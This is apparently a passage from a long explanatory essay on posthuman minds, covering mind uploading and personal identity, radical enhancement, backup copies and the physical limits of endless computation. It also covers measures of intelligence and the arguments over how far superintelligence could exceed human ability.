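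This example's assumption of steady loss may be too pessimistic. The philosopher Walter Glannon argues that a lifespan of 200 years or more would be undesirable because psychological connections could not last that long. Bostrom replies that people can already conceive of projects that would take centuries, that the old often remember early adulthood well, and that technology might improve memory. He adds that Glannon's reasoning implies that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up. This last reply works even if memories fade, but it requires rejecting the idea that a good future must remain strongly connected to the present.

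### Uploading, slowly and all at once

An emulation made neuron by neuron would matter little to the original person if it were not conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines tiny machines that replace neurons one at a time with devices that have the same inputs and outputs. The person behaves as before and still claims to be conscious. As the neurons are replaced, the person's consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade or persist.

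If experience disappeared suddenly, its presence would have depended on a single neuron, or part of one. If it faded, the person's experience would shrink, perhaps from colour to black and white, but they would believe nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both much less plausible than experience persisting.

His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which he acknowledges is a substantive claim. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological can also dispute the point about fading. The devices guarantee that the person will keep reporting rich experience whatever happens to the experience itself, so the reports are weak evidence that it hasn't faded.

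A conscious emulation of a person might still be somebody else. Chalmers notes that a perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences he has without being him. He gives two arguments about identity that lead to opposite conclusions.

One argument starts from gradual uploading. Each month, a surgeon replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits, and after 100 months none of the original is left. It is hard to believe that any one replacement turns Dave into someone else. If none does, the final system is Dave. The same process could take hours, minutes or seconds, and no particular speed looks fatal. So Dave should also survive instant destructive uploading, in which a machine replaces the whole brain at once.

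The argument has the form of an old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Perhaps survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually dies. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too.

The opposing argument starts with a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact. The next day there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. The natural view is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while the original brain exists, destroying that brain shouldn't turn him into Dave, so destructive uploading would kill Dave.

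An optimist can respond as Parfit did to the divided brain and say that Dave survives as both in the sense that matters. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages of gradual uploading carry identity from the old system to the new, and that instant uploading lacks them. Chalmers thinks these are each side's best replies. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards the same view of destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it.

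Some defenders of uploading argue that a person who could survive one method could survive any of them, because scanning and copying a brain is equivalent to replacing all its neurons at once, and instant replacement is equivalent to gradual replacement. The title of Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) names the opposing view, that people could survive some kinds of uploading but not others. A selective optimist can point out that in gradual replacement each new part works alongside the remaining brain, whereas a copy never works with the original. Parfit accepted any cause of psychological continuity, so he had no deep reason to care about this difference.

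The case is harder when two copies are made at once. Suppose a machine scans a woman, destroys her brain and starts two emulations at the same moment. Both remember her life and intend to carry on with it. On Parfit's view, she has lost nothing that matters. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes between a type and a token, such as a novel and one printed copy of it. Uploading preserves the type but not the token, and Walker thinks it may be worthwhile even so. But the two emulations begin to differ once their experiences do, and after a thousand years they may have little in common. They also have equal claims to one house and one marriage, and the theory of survival doesn't settle how to divide these between them.

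### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Even if a person could survive such changes, they might not be good for her. Bostrom, who calls a being posthuman if at least one of its general capacities far exceeds the present human range, considers three such capacities:

- **Healthspan** is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive.
- **Cognition** includes memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour.
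- **Emotion** is the capacity to enjoy life and respond appropriately to events and other people.

He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He leaves aside feasibility, cost and effects on society, and he accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched.

Bostrom's main evidence comes from people who already have more of some capacity than most. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 percent would not give up any of their remaining life in exchange for excellent health, and another 27.8 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. He also suspects that gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with less talent. If greater health and ability remain welcome up to the top of the human range, he thinks it is implausible that further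 gains would have no value.

The patients, though, were judging some extra months or years, not a tenth century of life. Bostrom admits that talented musicians may have become talented because they already cared unusually strongly about music, and he presents the argument as defeasible.

He also compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley. The range of possible posthuman lives is far larger than the human range, so the best possible lives are probably not all human ones. This is a reason to explore, but a larger range will also contain worse lives, and we can't infer from its size what a typical posthuman life would be like.

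Becoming posthuman could also destroy the person it was supposed to benefit. Bostrom thinks identity is safest if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add capacities without removing old ones, and leave memories, basic desires and many relationships in place. He compares the process to growing up. No infant survives into adulthood by a strict standard of identity, yet nobody thinks it bad for a child to mature. A person could also survive becoming posthuman if the standard is more generous.

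### Agar's objection

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that this kind of change would destroy much of what people have reason to value. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he opposes radical enhancement, by which he means raising significant human abilities to levels far beyond what is possible today. He has no general objection to smaller improvements.

Agar's argument relies on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Human friendships, sports and careers suit beings with roughly human abilities. A radically enhanced person might lose the ability to take part in them as humans do. She would gain other goods, but Agar doubts that these give a human being enough reason to give up the human ones. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he adds that a person's satisfaction after a transformation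 may be poor evidence that she was right to undergo it, because it has also altered how she judges her life. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's appeal to the best-placed judges.

Bostrom had already answered similar objections in 2008, arguing that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that a mind that finds old challenges trivial can take on harder ones. His reply is more convincing about music than about friendship. A person who thought a thousand times faster than her friends would wait what felt like a quarter of an hour for one of them to finish a one-second remark. Unless she could slow down, or her friends changed with her, she would lose something she now values.

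Agar's case is weaker against a community that changes slowly together. To object to that kind of change, he needs the stronger claim that people have no reason now to want goods they could grow into. Childhood counts against that claim. As Bostrom notes, children can't easily understand why adults value romantic love, but its value gives them some reason to want to grow up. Agar can answer that growing up is part of a human life and radical enhancement is not. He would then need to explain why the limits of the human species should determine what a person has reason to want.

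### Boredom and purpose in *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Machines do all useful work better than people can, and much effort outside work becomes pointless too. For example, a drug might produce the benefits of exercise. People can also edit their own moods and desires.

A mind with that power could switch off the feeling of boredom. This would not necessarily defeat Williams's third step, because he treated boredom as something close to a perception. On his account, Elina is responding to a real lack of things that matter to her. If he is right, removing the feeling would only stop her from noticing the lack. Bostrom therefore distinguishes feeling interested from having a life that is objectively interesting.

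Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), shows why the distinction matters. He is an emulation whose software gives him one consuming passion after another, and for a time he happily carves thousands of table legs. If pleasure is all that matters, his life is going well. Williams could object that carving has little to do with anything Peer cared about before the software changed him. But Peer chose to live this way, so the carving has some connection to his earlier aims.

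Purpose also remains possible in Bostrom's utopia, partly because people can adopt goals that require their own effort. A golfer who wants to get the ball into the hole under the rules of golf can't ask a machine to do it for her. But if she can edit her desires, she can delete the wish to win as soon as the game becomes difficult. Purposes that involve other people are harder to erase. If a friend wants her to write a song herself, no machine can do it for her, and the friend will still want the song even if she deletes her own wish to write it.

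## How long a mind could last and how much it could think, 1979 to 2026

Someone with good reasons to live for ever could still die from a crash, a fire, violence or some other cause. Suppose she has stopped ageing but has a constant 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000, chance of dying each year. She will live 2,000 years on average. She has about a 50 percent chance of dying within the first 1,400 years, a 37 percent chance of reaching 2,000, a 0.7 percent chance of reaching 10,000, and about a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of reaching 100,000.

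Making her ten times safer would raise her average lifespan to 20,000 years, still far from forever. It would help far more if the risk kept falling. If her yearly risk halved every century, her risk of dying would be about 5 percent in the first century, 2.5 percent in the second, 1.25 percent in the third, and so on. These risks add up to about 10 percent, so she would have roughly a 90 percent chance of never dying.

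### Backup copies

A single body probably can't keep getting safer without limit because, as Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) point out in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, some random events will get past any finite safety measure. They show that backup copies can make the risk of death keep falling. Their argument concerns only whether some copy survives, which may be little comfort to anyone who thinks a restored copy would be a different person.

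Suppose a mind has n copies, each with an independent probability q of failing in a given period, and the survivors replace any lost copies before the next period. The probability that all n copies fail in the same period is then qⁿ. If q is 0.01, three copies will all fail together about once in a million periods. A fixed number of copies only delays the mind's death, because a one-in-a-million risk in each period makes death nearly certain over enough periods.

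The number of copies therefore has to grow, but it can grow very slowly. Let it equal the number of digits in the number of the current period, with q still at 0.01:

| Periods | Copies | Chance of losing all copies in one period | Approximate chance over the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 10 to 99 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 to 999 | 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.09% |
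| 1,000 to 9,999 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.009% |

Each stage lasts ten times as long as the one before, but the risk in any one period is a hundred times smaller, so the risk for the whole stage is ten times smaller. The total risk across all stages is about 10 percent, so there is about a 90 percent chance that some copy survives forever. Keeping one extra copy throughout would raise this to about 99.9 percent. Even after a billion periods, the basic scheme needs only ten copies.

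Sandberg and Armstrong prove more generally that if the number of copies grows as the logarithm of time to base a, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero whenever a lies between 1 and 1/q. With q at 0.01, a must be below 100, because a larger base means copies are added too slowly. If the owner added a copy only each time the elapsed time had grown a thousandfold, each stage would be ten times riskier than the last, and all the copies would certainly be lost eventually.

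The weak point is the assumption that copies fail independently. Some correlation does little harm. If half the copies always fail together, eighteen copies are as safe as ten independent ones. But if a single event, such as a war or a flaw in their shared software, has a one-in-a-million chance per period of destroying every copy, average survival can't exceed a million periods, however many copies there are.

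Sandberg and Armstrong expect these common-mode risks to dominate in practice. Some come from the backup system, which might fail to notice a dead copy or restore a corrupted one. Independent management systems could guard against this, with further systems to replace any that fail. Outside threats are harder. Spreading the copies across space helps, but nothing travels faster than light, and matter that can store information may not last forever.

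### The energy cost of thinking

A mind also needs energy, partly because it has to clear its memory. Erasing a bit takes a memory cell from two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy, so entropy must rise by at least as much somewhere else. If the entropy leaves as heat, the least energy this can take is Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, in kelvin, of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature and a hundred times as many at 3 K.

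The limit applies only to erasing information. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state. In principle, the steps between the start and end of this process dissipate no energy. But a mind that learns must erase information to free up memory, and any physical memory picks up errors, which also require erasure to correct.

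In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates the maximum speed and storage of a computer made from one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. A system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. If all the kilogram's mass-energy went into computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. To an outside observer, this "ultimate laptop" would appear to have a temperature of about a billion kelvin.

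Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second, but a signal would need up to about a nanosecond to cross the litre, so distant parts would work almost independently. Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would remove the delay without changing the number of operations, but it would cut the memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and the figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. They also depend heavily on reversible computing. A kilogram converted entirely into energy would supply enough for about 3 × 10³⁷ bit erasures at 300 K. If every operation erased a bit, the laptop would use up its mass in less than a trillionth of a second.

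### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. If it always took the same amount, a finite store of energy could support only a finite amount of thought. In *Time Without End*, the physicist Dyson (1979) uses this dependence on temperature to argue that life in an expanding, cooling universe could continue for ever on a finite store.

Dyson assumes that consciousness depends on the structure of a mind rather than on its material. If so, a mind could move from flesh into something that works in the cold, perhaps a cloud of charged dust grains. He then proposes that if a creature could be copied with all its energies reduced by some factor, in surroundings colder by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences at a slower rate. A moment of consciousness that takes one second at 300 K would take 100 seconds at 3 K, and the creature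 would notice no difference. He admits that no experiment can yet test this scaling rule.

Dyson estimates that a person, who uses about 200 watts at 300 K, produces about 10²³ bits of entropy per moment. He calls this number Q, the creature's complexity, and it stays the same at every temperature. The energy needed per bit and the number of moments per second both fall in proportion to temperature. The power a creature needs is therefore proportional to the square of its temperature, so cooling from 300 K to 3 K cuts it by a factor of 10,000.

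The creature also has to get rid of its heat. Dyson shows that the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, faster than the power the creature uses. Below a certain temperature, a creature that is always awake would produce more heat than it could lose. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, with the electrons of the Earth's biosphere as its radiator, that limit is about 10⁻²¹ K. The society would have to stay above that temperature, so it would eventually run out of energy.

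Dyson's solution is for the society to alternate between thinking and hibernating, with its radiator still losing heat while it hibernates. If the share of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature T, its energy use and heat output both fall as T³, and the radiator can keep up. Subjective time then accumulates at a rate proportional to T².

Now let the temperature fall with time as t^(−p). Subjective time accumulates at a rate proportional to t^(−2p), and energy use falls as t^(−3p). Over an endless future, a rate that falls as t^(−s) adds up to a finite total if s is above 1 and to infinity otherwise. Any p between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore gives infinite subjective time for a finite amount of energy. Dyson picks 3/8, which gives this schedule for a society that starts at 300 K:

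| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Temperature | Share of time awake | Average power (today = 1) | Subjective time since today, in present ages of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | all | 1 | 0 |
| 10⁸ | 0.3 K | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | about 400 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0003 K | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | about 40,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.0000003 K | 1 in 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | about 4 million |

Dyson estimates that a society like ours would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to last forever, less than the Sun radiates in a day. The same strategy fails in a collapsing universe, because as the background grew hotter, life would need infinite energy to have even a finite amount of subjective time.

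Endless thought also needs memory. Dyson thinks immortality is hardly worth having if people must eventually erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experience. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity, so he suggests analog records such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, a civilisation could measure that angle more and more precisely, so the number of digits it could store would grow with the logarithm of time.

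Each tenfold increase in the age of the universe adds only one decimal digit of memory per angle and multiplies subjective time on Dyson's schedule by about 1.8. The society could always record something new, but the share of its past that it remembered would shrink towards zero.

Even with infinite subjective time, a closed, deterministic mind with a fixed digital memory could have only a finite number of different thoughts, a further problem that Dyson doesn't discuss. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so the mind must eventually return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself exactly. This could take an enormous amount of time, since even 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

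### The objections of Krauss and Starkman

Dyson had to guess how the universe would expand. In the late 1990s, astronomers found evidence that the expansion is accelerating. They now call whatever causes the acceleration "dark energy". In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's scheme fails in an accelerating universe, and probably in any universe.

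In the simplest case, dark energy is a cosmological constant, so its density never changes. Every observer then has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach them. The horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A mind can't cool below this temperature without using energy for refrigeration, so erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy. A finite store of energy therefore allows only a finite number of erasures.

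But the floor is so low that, on the schedule in the table, Dyson's society would take about 10⁹⁵ years to reach it. By then it would have had about 10³² years of subjective time. It could add only a finite amount after that, so a constant dark energy allows an immensely long life but not an endless one.

Krauss and Starkman argue that the energy any civilisation can collect is finite in other universes too, because matter thins out faster than mining machines can extend their reach. This limit doesn't rule out Dyson's scheme, which needs only finite energy, but hibernation raises a separate problem because a sleeping society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and one built from a finite number of parts will eventually fail, leaving the society asleep. Backup clocks would help, but on Sandberg and Armstrong's rule their number would have to keep growing, which is impossible with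 a finite supply of matter.

The broadest objection comes from quantum mechanics. Krauss and Starkman argue that every computation involving erasure gives off some heat and leaves the system in a lower energy state. An infinite number of such computations would need infinitely many lower energy states, which no finite system has. They also consider computation with almost no heat loss, but argue that a mind with finite memory must erase something to observe the world or start a new calculation. A mind that only reshuffled the same data might go on for ever, but they don't think it would count as alive.

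In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) concedes that digital life can't last for ever. A digital mind stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them. Once the temperature is far below the smallest gap, the mind can no longer absorb or emit energy, and it freezes. But Dyson argues that a cloud of dust grains, held together by electric and magnetic forces, could process information through the continuous positions and motions of its grains. Energy gaps would never freeze the cloud, because it would spread out as it cooled, and this would open more quantum states to each grain. The number of states per grain would grow with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so a cloud ten times as wide would have about 32 times as many.

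This is a reasonable answer to the argument about energy gaps, at least if a thinking cloud is possible. It does not address the horizon, which would keep a cloud as warm as anything else and limit how far it could spread. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson wrote in 2004 that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues. If he did, he and his critics disagreed mainly about universes unlike the one we seem to live in.

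The acceleration might not continue in the same way. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that the fate of life depends on the nature of dark energy, which may change with time, and that life cannot last forever in most of the competing models. If dark energy faded, the horizon radiation would cool too, and there would be no permanent minimum temperature. Evidence that dark energy is weakening would therefore reopen Dyson's case for analog minds, but Krauss and Starkman's other objections would still apply.

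### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation might save its energy until the universe cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 K and will fall to the temperature of the cosmological horizon in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, the mass-energy of the Earth could support more computation in the far future than that of the whole observable universe could now.

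They offer this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Old civilisations may have claimed their territory long ago and gone to sleep. They would have to be well coordinated, since a single impatient group could reveal their presence.

The full gain would be hard to achieve because thinking produces heat. A civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster that used one watt would warm itself to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K, far above the temperature floor, though it could still erase about 4 × 10³³ bits per second. Cutting the power ten-thousandfold would allow only ten times as many erasures from the same store of energy. Close to the floor, radiating away the heat of a single erasure would take about 10¹⁷ years.

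Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the case for waiting wrongly assumes a civilisation has to dump the entropy from its computing into the background radiation. The present universe is full of matter that is out of equilibrium and can absorb entropy. If a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and push the entropy into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the bodies were at the start, not on the temperature of the background radiation, so erasing bits early doesn't reduce the total.

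A civilisation gains by waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. After that, the cooling sky is its only source of further work. In Bennett and colleagues' model, a civilisation whose matter is at 3 K could erase about ten times as many bits by waiting for the background to cool to 0.003 K as by waiting for 0.03 K. If it drew on the temperature difference continuously as the sky cooled, it would get almost nothing. Even then, it could start computing earlier by boxing in some of the background radiation and using it as a new cold body, for as long as it could find matter for the boxes.

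Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out features of the real universe that could overturn both sides' conclusions. But their main point relies only on ordinary thermodynamics, and it undermines aestivation as an explanation for why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Stars are using up a resource that a civilisation could use today, so an ambitious one has a reason to gather matter early rather than sleep first. The amount of information it can ultimately erase depends mostly on how much matter it controls and how far that matter is from equilibrium.

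### What "near-immortal" can mean

A lifespan can be measured in calendar time, subjective time or the amount of thinking done, and these measures can differ greatly. Vinge's million-fold faster mind would experience 2,000 subjective years in under 18 hours, while a mind that hibernates for a trillion years gains no subjective time. A claim that some mind could live for a billion years therefore means little unless we know which measure it uses.

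Measured in years, the physical limits are remote. Dyson estimates that the last ordinary stars will cool within about 10¹⁴ years and that galaxies will lose most of their stars by about 10¹⁹. If protons decay, which nobody has observed, matter will eventually break down, though Sandberg and colleagues say this would take at least 10³⁴ years. If they don't, even solid rock will flow like a liquid over about 10⁶⁵ years, so no record or circuit would keep its shape without repair. Krauss and Starkman doubt that life can last forever, but they put the physical limit on a civilisation's life somewhere above 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years.

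Energy is not the tightest constraint either. A single kilogram of matter, converted completely, would supply Dyson's 200 watts for about 14 million years.

"Near-immortal" is therefore a defensible description of a mind that doesn't age and has well-separated backups, if the term means an extremely long life rather than an endless one. The mind's lifespan will probably depend on disasters that hit every copy at once, including a change of aims that all the copies share. To have an even chance of outlasting the stars, it would need to keep the combined risk of those disasters below about 1 in 140 trillion per year.

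## Whether there is much room above human intelligence, 2007 to 2026

A mind could live for an extremely long time without being more intelligent than a person. IQ tests can't measure how far intelligence could rise above the human level, because they only rank people against other people. Answering that question requires a definition of intelligence that applies to any kind of mind.

### A scale with an upper end

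After comparing many definitions from psychology, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

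To turn the definition into a number, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

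The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think that choosing 10 is part of being intelligent, so their measure rewards agents that favour simple explanations.

On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it is useless outside one fairly complex environment. A crude program that only records which actions have worked would score higher.

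An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and starts by giving simpler ones more probability, using the same weights. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can do badly in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average.

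If we accept the definition, intelligence is a continuum with an upper end. The human level has no special status in the mathematics, and we can't tell from the mathematics how far below the top people are. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would score, and they suspect that the human brain, much of which is specialised for human senses, might not do especially well against some learning algorithms.

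The result also doesn't show that anyone could build a machine near the top. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. But the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. The same problem makes the measure hard to use as a test, though Legg and Veness (2011) attempted a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

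The weighting is also open to dispute, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose one agent always wins at chess and always loses at cards, while another does the reverse. If chess takes 100 bits to describe in some language and the card game takes 103, the chess player scores eight times as much across the two games. A language that reverses those lengths also reverses the scores. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

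*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, because the tasks people care about may not be the ones with short descriptions. One could count only tasks of human interest, but Genewein and colleagues point out that doing so strictly would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

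### Bostrom's three forms

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how long an agent takes to think. Agent and environment take turns, so a mind that needs a century for each move can score as well as one that answers at once. In practice the difference would be enormous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats speed as one of three ways in which a mind could surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them:

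- A **speed superintelligence**, like Vinge's "weak superhumanity", does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation that runs ten thousand times as fast as a brain and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A million AI scientists who divided up the study of cancer among themselves might be an example.
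- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Such a mind might spot an error in a million-line program as easily as people recognise a face.

Bostrom once drew the boundary differently. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

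The forms suit different tasks. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only somewhat sooner than one person would. If the task were to produce ten unrelated reports, the ten people would do about as well as the sped-up person. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually create the others, so in the long run all three could accomplish the same things.

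Speed and numbers are the easiest forms of greater intelligence to defend. Given one machine as capable as a person, engineers could try to run it faster or make more copies. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, but an emulated brain wouldn't necessarily be that much faster than a biological one, because simulating a single neuron may take many operations. The case for a better quality of thinking relies more on analogies, such as Vinge's comparison between people and dogs. It would be surprising if evolution had stopped exactly where no further step of that kind was possible.

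### What digital minds gain, and what still limits them

Genewein and colleagues published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and have since revised it. Besides their test against tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, they considered a stricter one, under which a superintelligence must perform as well alone as with a large group of human helpers. They prefer the test against experts, partly because a machine that needed no help with its thinking would still need people to ask it for results they found worthwhile.

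They list several advantages of digital minds that increase as computers improve. A digital mind can take in whole books in seconds, think faster or along more lines at once, and hold far more in working memory. They also list the abilities to move between computers and make exact copies, which help such minds last.

Digital minds can also share experience directly. A surgeon has to teach a new technique to each student, but when identical AI systems learn in parallel, engineers can average the changes to their networks and apply the result to every copy. However, recordings of another agent's choices don't always contain enough information to teach good decisions.

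Digital minds may have some disadvantages too. Brains might use less energy, since analog computation can in principle be more efficient. Genewein and colleagues also discuss a suggestion by the AI researcher Neil Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they communicate so slowly. Machines that exchange data quickly might never need such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of these models anyway, though perhaps not enough.

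Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we consider groups of AI systems. They also list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. |
| Real time | A ten-year study of ageing takes ten years unless a simulation can replace it. |
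| Manipulating matter | A chip factory takes time, energy and materials to build, however good the design. |
| Ignorance | No one can work out a fact that the available measurements leave open. |
| Complexity | Some problems become exponentially harder to solve exactly as they grow. |
| Logic | No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. |

A fast mind would be especially frustrated by having to wait for events in the physical world. To an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, a one-week experiment would feel as if it took almost two hundred years.

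The limits on complexity can be just as severe. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work of solving it exactly, a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more items in the same time. But such results often describe the worst case, and a clever approximation may be good enough with a tiny fraction of the work. So, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, the list doesn't settle whether particular achievements, such as a cure for ageing, are possible.

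### Whether people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be superior in kind to ours. He calls people universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he starts with hardware, arguing that the brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory. If someone builds a faster machine with more memory, he says, people can use the same technology to extend their own thinking.

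The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that people never could, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special hardware such a concept required could only be another kind of computer. An artificial device could calculate the same signals and pass them to a human brain, giving the person the missing ability.

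Deutsch's argument moves rather quickly from running a program to understanding something. A person could work through a chess program by hand and play its moves without any idea why they were good. At one step per second, they would also need about 32 years to follow one second's work by a processor that performs a billion steps per second. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's view to the claim that all computers are equally capable because each can in theory run any program. A reader's comment in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* similarly says that limits of quantity amount to limits of quality here.

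The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, presses Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, a level at which people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, such people lack knowledge and interest rather than capacity, much as someone from another culture might. Patel then cites a correlation of about 0.8 between the IQs of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat the children could explain it. This is possible, but he doesn't say what the feature is.

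Even if Deutsch is right, there is plenty of room above present-day people. Someone who had added enough hardware to keep up with a superintelligence would already be a posthuman mind. His argument challenges only the strongest version of quality superintelligence, in which people would be unable to understand some ideas whatever hardware they added.

### Chaos and missing data

More intelligence may also be of little use where the world is hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) uses chaos theory to show that some skills have a low ceiling, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

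AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* works through a simpler case. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Cutting the initial error from a thousand atoms' width to one would let a player predict only about four more bounces, and no amount of thinking about pinball would extend the prediction further.

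Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable as well. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If the effect is large, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people. Brain emulation would also be harder, because engineers might have to model the proteins in each neuron instead of using a simple model of the neuron.

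A reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, objects that by the same reasoning humans couldn't plan, yet they do. Intelligent agents can also control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that many tasks have much room above the human level. How much the limits matter depends on how many important tasks have low ceilings that people have nearly reached, and chaos theory alone isn't enough to determine that.

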